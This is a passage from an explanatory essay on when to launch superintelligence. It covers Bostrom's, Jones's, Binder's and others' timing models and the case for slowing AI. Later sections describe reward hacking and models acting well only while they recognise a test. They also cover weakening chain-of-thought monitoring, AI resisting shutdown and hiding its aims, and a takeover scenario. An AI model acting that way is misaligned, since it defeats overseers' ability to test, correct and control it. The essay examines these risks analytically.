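Bostrom adds three refinements, one at a time. The table shows the best wait in years, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for a starting risk of 50%. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above. He measures progress by the share of the risk that researchers remove each year, so the 10% column differs slightly from the worked case.

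| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | 29.1 | 11.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Life after launch is twice as good | launch now | 6.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Extra years matter less the more one has | 4.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

*Discounting.* People often care less about a benefit the later it comes. Even at a modest discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years enjoyed now, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The limit on acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice therefore drops from 97% to 44%. Discounting also explains why the best wait in the slowest case rises from zero to 29 years.

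A better quality of life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner, since every year of waiting is a year without it. If the improvement is large enough, impatience becomes a reason to hurry. But no improvement would justify launching at every level of risk, because the larger the improvement, the more people lose if the launch goes wrong. With 3% discounting and risk falling 10% a year, waiting is still better whenever the risk is above about 35%, however large the improvement.

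Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a standard economic formula for diminishing returns, in which each extra year adds a little less value than the one before. He bases the rate of decline on studies of how people value length of life. This makes the best waits somewhat longer. The adjustment is still mild, since someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. With all three refinements, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21% in the 10% column and 48% in the 1% column.

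The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a gamble, and many of them may die before the risk falls. Some ethicists give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and Bostrom argues that doing so would favor an earlier launch. He notes that poorer people have fewer years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

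Bostrom also considers the "full cup" idea, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but years beyond that add little. This would favour a later launch, since the young would have the most to lose. He rejects the idea. He thinks people undervalue late life mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

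The study is good evidence that very old people want to keep living. But it fits poorly with Bostrom's assumption that life could become twice as good, because patients who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health value it at most 9% above their present condition. Bostrom also has great wealth and restored youth in mind, but these patients evidently value survival well above comfort.

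### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

All the waits so far are based on the assumptions that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research advances steadily. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the time into stages. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and he assumes the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He therefore expects the risk to fall faster, by 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. After that, the decline slows to its earlier rate for five years and then to 2% a year.

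Suppose AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and researchers make progress at the slower of the two early rates. The risk falls to about 39% by the time AGI arrives. The best plan is then to wait about 16 months, until the risk is about 20%, before launching. If the starting risk were 20%, the best pause would be only nine months, and if it were 95%, the best pause would be five years.

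Bostrom then supposes people could also speed up the first stage. In the same example, they would do best to build AGI immediately, pause for the same 16 months, and then launch. The risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%, but people would get the benefits five years sooner. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before deploying it widely.

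Bostrom also tries adding safety tests. In this version, the researchers no longer know how dangerous their system is, and its chance of failing each test equals the true risk. In the five-year example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other examples, good results allow an earlier launch. He concludes that people should plan how to respond to evidence rather than fix a launch date in advance. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

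The pauses Bostrom recommends depend heavily on the schedule he chose. Waits of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. Researchers would plausibly learn a lot from the real system, but Bostrom has no measurement of how much. His advice to hurry is even weaker, because in his model the only harm from rushing is losing the safety research that people would have done in the meantime. A real race might also produce a more dangerous system or leave nobody able to stop for 16 months at the end. He acknowledges that nobody controls the timing, and he lists many ways an attempt to pause could go wrong.

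### How much depends on living for centuries?

The 97% figure depends entirely on radical life extension, since it drops to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years. The best waiting times can change just as much. Putting 60 years in place of 1,400 in the timing rule, with the same 50% starting risk, gives these results:

- At a rate of 1% a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 74 years, longer than most people now alive would live.
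- At 10% a year, it goes from 9.5 years to 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 7%.
- At 100% a year, it goes from 3 years to 4.

By contrast, assuming an even longer life hardly changes the result. With a life expectancy of a million years, the best wait in the 10% case is 9.2 years instead of 9.5. The argument for haste therefore depends on superintelligence ending most deaths from ageing, but not on exactly how long people would live afterwards. Either way, the advice to wait only a few years when safety research is going very fast still holds. So does the point that the best time to pause is when researchers are learning fastest, because it doesn't depend on lifespan.

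It also matters whether people could live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes that people confidently expect the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a much safer launch with a smaller risk of dying than a ten-year wait carries now. In the five-year example, if death rates fell to his post-launch level as soon as AGI arrived, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. Several readers rightly complained that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. He thinks large falls in mortality would take time even with near-AGI systems, because treatments must be tested and delivered to patients worldwide. But the same delays could hold up the cures that superintelligence designs.

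### Would people agree to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answered a similar objection after posting the paper on LessWrong. He said that a patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the odds to help her, and that who ought to decide about AI is a separate question. He also expects the actual decision to come from a far from ideal process. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the analogy with surgery still fails because a patient can avoid the risk of surgery by refusing it, while a minority who voted against superintelligence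 would face the risk along with everyone else.

Häggström also doubts that people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, and that they would not accept even 1%. He has no survey to support this, and people's first reaction to a strange question may not be their considered view. The Future of Life Institute's poll of Americans is consistent with his guess, but it didn't ask what risk people would take for a longer life.

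Other readers pointed out that people want things besides more years for themselves, such as happy children and a world that goes on after them. Bostrom notes that a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want an earlier one for his parents' sake. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, but they may not. A ten-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, so a decade's delay would put her at little risk, while a 20% risk at launch would be by far the greatest danger she faced. For her 85-year-old grandmother, the delay is the greater danger. An average death rate hides this conflict and leaves out children not yet born.

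### Footnote 21

One reader thought footnote 21 undermined Bostrom's whole argument. In it, Bostrom says that the risk of doom can stand more generally for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. In the now-or-never model, then, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. The reader asked whether anyone would kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while a surviving 3% could rebuild.

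Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people at random may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers are the same. He also said that such a lottery would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, an inequality many people object to. The first reply works better for a government deciding whether to forbid superintelligence than for a company deciding whether to launch it, since the company would itself be imposing the risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. The second reply is sound, but an objection to the lottery doesn't justify the gamble on superintelligence.

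He added that his later models include some of what the simplest one leaves out. The reader replied that launching at a high risk can still be the best choice in those models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people following the basic timing rule would launch when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

The models also include only two outcomes, a long life or death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment. But some readers pointed out that survivors might live in permanent servitude to an AI or to the few people who controlled it. If some outcomes are worse than death, the limits on acceptable risk should be lower.

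### People who care about more than themselves

The broadest objection is that the person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses it, gives no weight to the survival of humanity. He told critics he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, or that he would hold it after considering everything. He thinks it deserves some votes in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions that gives weight to several moral theories. He wrote in the paper that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

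Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing ahead and then disown it. That is harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share. But Bostrom repeats the restriction in his conclusion and then calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence, as if the analogy held without that restriction. When a reader predicted that people would quote the paper without its qualifications, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

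Defenders of Bostrom's approach argued that people don't care much about humanity's future, citing falling birth rates and how little governments spend on distant generations. His critics replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries, and that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone lived happily but nobody could have children. Both sides can be right, because a person may care much less about future people than about their own family and still think extinction would be a terrible loss.

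Even limited concern for the future changes the results a great deal. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. If risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year, they could wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 7%. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and warned that people who cared only about their own survival should be willing to accept more.

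## How does the answer change when future generations count?

People who count only those alive today can have good reason to accept a large risk to get superintelligence a few years sooner. On the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live later, extinction would mean the loss of far more than eight billion lives, so the case for haste is much weaker. Some case for haste remains, because humanity could also die out while it waits.

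### Ten million years for one percentage point

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what looks like an argument for speed. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so any delay in spreading through space means that fewer people ever live. Bostrom roughly estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so at one generation per century, each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives. If the civilisation ran minds on computers instead, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

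He nevertheless concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed, because the future could be so long. He gave the result without the steps, but they are short. Suppose a civilisation that survives lasts T years and contains v lives in each of them. If its chance of surviving is p, the expected number of lives is p·v·T. A delay of d years loses p·v·d of them, while raising the chance of survival by Δp gains about Δp·v·T. The loss and the gain are equal when:

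d = (Δp/p)·T

If T is a billion years and p is close to 1, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 10 million years. If p is 50%, the same reduction justifies about 20 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote "over 10 million years". By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

The trade between safety and delay depends heavily on Bostrom's assumption that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. If people discounted future lives by even 1% a year, one percentage point of safety would be worth a delay of about one year instead of ten million. The trade doesn't depend on whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or far more computer minds, because the number of lives per year cancels out.

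Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more weight on speed, since people alive today must survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 argument for a fairly early launch is consistent with that point. He said the matching analysis for the impersonal view "might never get done".

### How much extinction risk is wealth worth?

The future Bostrom describes is so large that ordinary prosperity hardly counts. The Stanford economist Charles Jones gave prosperity more weight in *The AI Dilemma* (2024; working paper 2023). He imagined a planner who decides how many years, T, to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀·e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones set g at 10%, five times the usual American growth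 rate, and tried 1% and 2% for δ, values he called "completely made up".

The planner should continue as long as δ·v(c) is less than g, where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at around $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If the yearly risk δ is 1%, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the gain g of 10%, so the extra year is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

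As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to extra consumption, so v rises. At a risk of 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, without limit. If γ is 2, consumption can improve life only up to a ceiling. In Jones's units, a year of life for an average American is now worth 6, and infinite wealth would raise that only to 7.

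| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Many economists think γ is above 1, so the cautious rows are the more plausible ones.

Jones then had the planner choose between using AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never using it. He also let AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The next table shows the largest risk the planner should accept.

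| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one. Extra wealth can make a year only so good, and people soon get close to that limit. Longer lives add whole years, which are also what extinction would take away.

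In this model, giving more weight to the future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, as Bostrom would expect, but less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. In the first case, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. In the second, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and at the discount rate he chose, this makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much as the future without it. He also tried a version in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, and the acceptable risk was then 50%.

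These limits apply only to a choice between AI now and AI never. A planner who can wait for a safer launch gives up the longer lives only during the delay, which is a small loss over a long future. Jones acknowledged that he had left out waiting and safety research. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added the option of pausing first. After a correction to the code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

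Jones's planner, like Bostrom's in footnote 21, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones noted that many people disagree, and that their view would lead to lower limits.

### When waiting is dangerous too

In Jones's model, humanity cannot go extinct if the planner does without AI. Binder's 2021 timing model instead assumes a constant background risk b of extinction each year, for example from nuclear war or engineered diseases. Launching superintelligence carries a one-off risk r, which falls as safety research continues. A successful launch makes humanity permanently safe, and the only aim is to reach that point.

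Each year of waiting improves the chance of a successful launch, 1 − r, but humanity may die out first. It should wait as long as the proportional improvement is greater than b. If r falls at a constant rate k, that improvement is k·r/(1 − r), and setting it equal to b gives the best time to launch:

r = b/(b + k)

If background risk is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should launch when launch risk has fallen to about 1%. The table applies the formula to a starting launch risk of 50%. The last column shows the best waiting times from Bostrom's 2026 model, which counts only the life expectancy of people alive today.

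| Rate at which launch risk falls | Launch when risk is at or below | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 9% | 170 years | none |
| 10% a year | 1% | 39 years | 9.5 years |
| 100% a year | 0.1% | 6 years | 3 years |

In the 10% case, humanity has a 95% chance of reaching safety if it waits 39 years to launch, and an 80% chance if it waits 9.5 years. Many people alive today would die during the longer wait, but Binder's model leaves out their deaths.

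The result also depends heavily on the background risk, which nobody knows. If that risk is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait in the 10% case falls from 39 years to 17, and the acceptable launch risk rises from 1% to 9%. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might use the higher figure even if humanity as a whole faces the lower one. Binder therefore warned that sharing a safety technique could backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12% to 8%, that government might launch at once instead of waiting, and others would lose time they could have used to make the system much safer or to prevent the launch.

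Some of the background risk comes from AI itself. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates *state hazard*, the danger of keeping a model of a given capability in use, from *step hazard*, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Taking two years over an advance instead of one leaves the step hazard the same but adds a year of state hazard. During a pause the step hazard stops, but the models already in use remain dangerous. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

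### Can growth make the world safer?

Binder treats the background risk as fixed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that it depends on technology and wealth, and that faster growth often lowers the total risk humanity faces.

In one model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. If people develop technology twice as fast, they spend half as long at each dangerous level and face half the risk on the way through. Faster growth is then safer overall if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Stopping for ever at a dangerous level doesn't prevent one either, since even a 0.1% yearly risk adds up to a 50% chance of catastrophe within 700 years.

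Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the yearly risk would eventually fall because safety is a luxury. In a poor society, extra consumption is so valuable that people accept new dangers to get it. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed a similar path as countries developed.

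In the model, society could consume as much as its level of technology, A, but it consumes only a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is δ̄·A^α·x^β, where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. A planner chooses x to best balance consumption and survival.

One example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, with today's risk set at 0.1% a year. On the planner's best path, the risk peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving all man-made dangers. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

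That gain is modest, and the same figures can justify a pause. A ten-year pause at a risk of 0.1% a year adds about one percentage point of risk. If the pause reduced the risk from launching superintelligence by more than that, it would make humanity safer.

The argument for growth also fails, or reverses, under several conditions:

- *Safety can't keep up.* If α is at least as large as β, society can avoid catastrophe only by giving up almost all consumption, so the speed of growth makes no difference.
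- People may go on wanting more consumption too strongly. If γ is 1 or less, even the planner never spends enough on safety to avoid an eventual catastrophe, and if it is below 1, faster growth can bring the catastrophe sooner.
- *Only the dangerous technologies speed up.* In one of their examples, protective tools and policies improve on a fixed timetable. Accelerating everything else takes humanity from having some chance of survival to having none.
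- *Inventing is the dangerous part.* If each new invention carries a fixed risk, speed makes no difference. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them in turn, speed adds to the risk, although good policy can partly or fully offset this.
- Governments may respond badly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from the best available. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an earlier version of the model, objected that countries afraid of conquest will spend money on dangerous technology however rich they are.

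AI developers nearly meet several of these conditions. They are speeding up one technology much more than the rest, much of the danger comes from training and launching new systems, and they are competing with one another. The model is a more convincing argument against long stagnation of the whole economy than against slowing frontier AI for a few years.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the earlier version for a different reason. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that the model attributed risk to consumption, when the most worrying dangers probably come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model, in which technology raises risk directly, answers his objection.

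In a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner. They say the model doesn't support having hardly any restrictions on AI, which they think may be Andreessen's position.

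### Can anyone predict the effects of a delay on the far future?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett (2026) objects to considering the far future at all. He writes that experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over the next thirty years, so nobody can credibly say what delaying AI will do over billions of years. He argues that policymakers should concentrate on the effects they can predict, such as medical progress and economic growth.

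One commenter, Charlie Guthmann, replied that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms and then assume the benefits. Extinction is also easier to reason about than housing in one respect, because it is permanent, while the effects of most policies fade or become mixed up with everything else.

Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that destroys all complex life. He thinks AI is different because the systems that killed humanity would probably survive, build a civilisation and spread through space. Eight billion people would die, which he calls an absolute disaster, but intelligent life would still have its long future. Some reply that such a future would be worthless because AI systems would not be conscious. Barnett sees no reason why only biological minds should matter.

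If he is right, people should weigh the risk to those alive today against the lives AI could save. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to cut it by one. Counting lives supports both judgments. Roughly 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so even if AI could prevent every death, a year's delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. A decade's delay would have to cut it by about 8.

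Toby Tremlett, another commenter, pointed out that people might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. The power stations would then fail, and no AI civilisation would follow. Barnett's argument doesn't cover that kind of extinction.

In the strongest reply to the argument about replacement, a commenter called Denkenberger said that the argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. Even a slight difference in value would become enormous over billions of years. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover now would probably only delay humans' loss of control, and that the delay would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control in the end, but says Barnett's answer requires certainty that they will. If there is a one-in-a-billion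 chance that humans will keep control for good, and 10²³ future lives depend on it, the expected number of lives at stake is 10¹⁴, more than 10,000 times the number of people alive today.

Denkenberger's arithmetic is sound, and it shows that the far future can't be dismissed just because humans will probably lose control eventually. But it doesn't show that delay is better, because the same multiplication applies to any small chance that delay makes the far future worse, such as by giving a dictatorship time to build superintelligence first. People still need evidence about which effect is more likely, and Barnett is right to ask for a reason to think that a delay would do lasting good. One possible reason is *lock-in*, in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. If the first superintelligence could lock in its aims, extra years spent getting those aims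 right might make a permanent difference. A *long reflection*, a period in which humanity decides what future it wants before doing anything irreversible, might also make a permanent difference.

| Argument | Assumptions that favour speed | Assumptions that favour delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Later lives count for less; waiting doesn't make AI safer | All lives count equally; waiting makes AI even slightly safer |
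| Jones | Extra wealth keeps its value; AI lengthens lives; the choice is now or never | Extra wealth soon loses its value; AI brings only wealth; a safer launch is possible later |
| Binder | High background risk; safety research achieves almost nothing | Low background risk; safety research makes steady progress |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Danger comes from existing technology; richer societies buy more safety | Danger comes from rapid invention; safety lags behind; governments respond badly |
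| Barnett and his critics | An AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one; humans will lose control anyway | A human future would be better; a delay could have permanent effects |

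## Why do many researchers want AI slowed or stopped?

The models of when to launch superintelligence all start from a probability that the launch kills everyone, and none of them explains where that number comes from. Researchers who want AI slowed or stopped think it is high, and they argue from three premises:

1. Developers are making AI more capable faster than they are learning to understand and align it.
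2. AI has begun to speed up AI research, which is likely to widen the gap.
3. Some failures would be permanent, so nobody could learn from them and try again.

If all of this is true, developers who continue at the current pace may well build a system they can't control or recover from. Whether people would use a slowdown well is a separate question.

### How an AI could end up with the wrong aims

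Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well, first at predicting text and then at tasks that people or other programs grade. They don't write the model's aims into it directly, and they can see from the scores how it behaves but not why. Suppose they reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests. A model that tries to write good code will do well, and so will one that tries to pass the tests by any available means. Developers can't tell the two apart until the second finds a way to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

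Developers look for such problems before release, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the alignment tests from the capability tests, often because the surroundings looked fake or the temptation looked planted. Developers also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but that safeguard may be getting weaker too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor models and found many of them declining, some faster than expected.

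An AI system with the wrong aims does little damage if it is weak. A very capable one would have reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather money and computing power, and to hide its intentions, because these help with almost any aim. Engineers can study a plane crash and build a safer plane, but they couldn't do the same after an AI had copied itself onto computers around the world or killed the people who would have fixed it.

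The weakest step in the argument is from flawed training to a determined pursuit of power. Models learn from human writing and feedback, so they may pick up roughly what people want, and a small error in training might make an assistant irritating rather than power-seeking. People who accept the rest of the argument disagree about this step, so they give very different odds of disaster.

### From near-certain doom to a danger that care could reduce

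Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the least hopeful. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection. Our ancestors left more children if they sought out energy-rich food, so they evolved a liking for sweetness, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to depart from its training in the same way, pursuing strange aims that nobody chose once it has the power. Hardly any of those aims would require living people, who would also be using resources the AI could use and might build a rival to it. They expect a superintelligence to win any conflict, so they want governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide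 and enforce the halt.

The comparison with evolution shows that aims can drift, but not that the drift will be lethal. Unlike evolution, developers can look inside the system they are training and change the test when it begins to cheat. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers understand little of what they see inside a model, and that no test on a weaker system can show how a superintelligence will behave. Their answer gives good reason to fear failure, but it doesn't show that failure is nearly certain.

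*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes two dangers of advanced AI. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its research, and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, staff find signs that the AI is misaligned, but the company continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company returns to a more transparent model and succeeds in aligning its successors. A small committee of officials and executives then controls the most powerful technology in history, and nobody outside can make it give up that control. Solving alignment therefore removes only one of the two dangers. The scenario is a forecast and not a proof, though it draws on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

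Amodei thinks the danger is serious and that developers can reduce it. In September 2026 he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He accepted that it hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage, but thought that equally misaligned and more capable agents could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

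Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of human extinction close to 100% if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he saw a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the first assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, while the other two allow for the possibility that nobody does and also cover disasters short of extinction. But they still reflect a real disagreement, which explains why Amodei would slow AI development while the others would stop it.

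Olle Häggström favours stopping AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) describes a driver going at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 won't save him if he doesn't know where the edge is. The analogy is fair if the driver learns nothing by slowing down. Amodei's case depends on researchers learning more about where the danger lies as they study current models.

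### How far does AI already speed up AI research?

For most of 2026 the evidence came from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* showed that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as before, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware highlighted a more telling figure from the same disclosures. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. In May 2025 its best model made the code run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 an unreleased model made it run about 52 times as fast. But this is a narrow task with a clear score, and research also involves deciding what to try.

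The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

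The figure of two is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers lowers the result to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80%, or for METR's view that nothing obvious will stop the acceleration next year.

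A doubling may sound modest, but it implies a much larger gain for researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes like this:

- *From capabilities to software.* Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, better methods must now supply three times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
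- *From software to labour.* Finding better methods takes both people's work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it must speed up by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
- The easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, which pushes the figure up to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, close to Cotra's result. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and her result depends heavily on the starting figure. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation implies that methods improve 1.8 times as fast and labour speeds up a little over threefold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

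Part of the acceleration had another cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance contributed to the jump in late 2025. A one-off improvement in method can raise the pace without starting recursive self-improvement.

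Anthropic was cautious at first. In a document released in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

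METR's findings changed some forecasts quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and warns against treating it as the expected outcome. His view seems the better reading of the evidence, which is one company's benchmark trend over a single year.

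### What happened in the incidents of 2026

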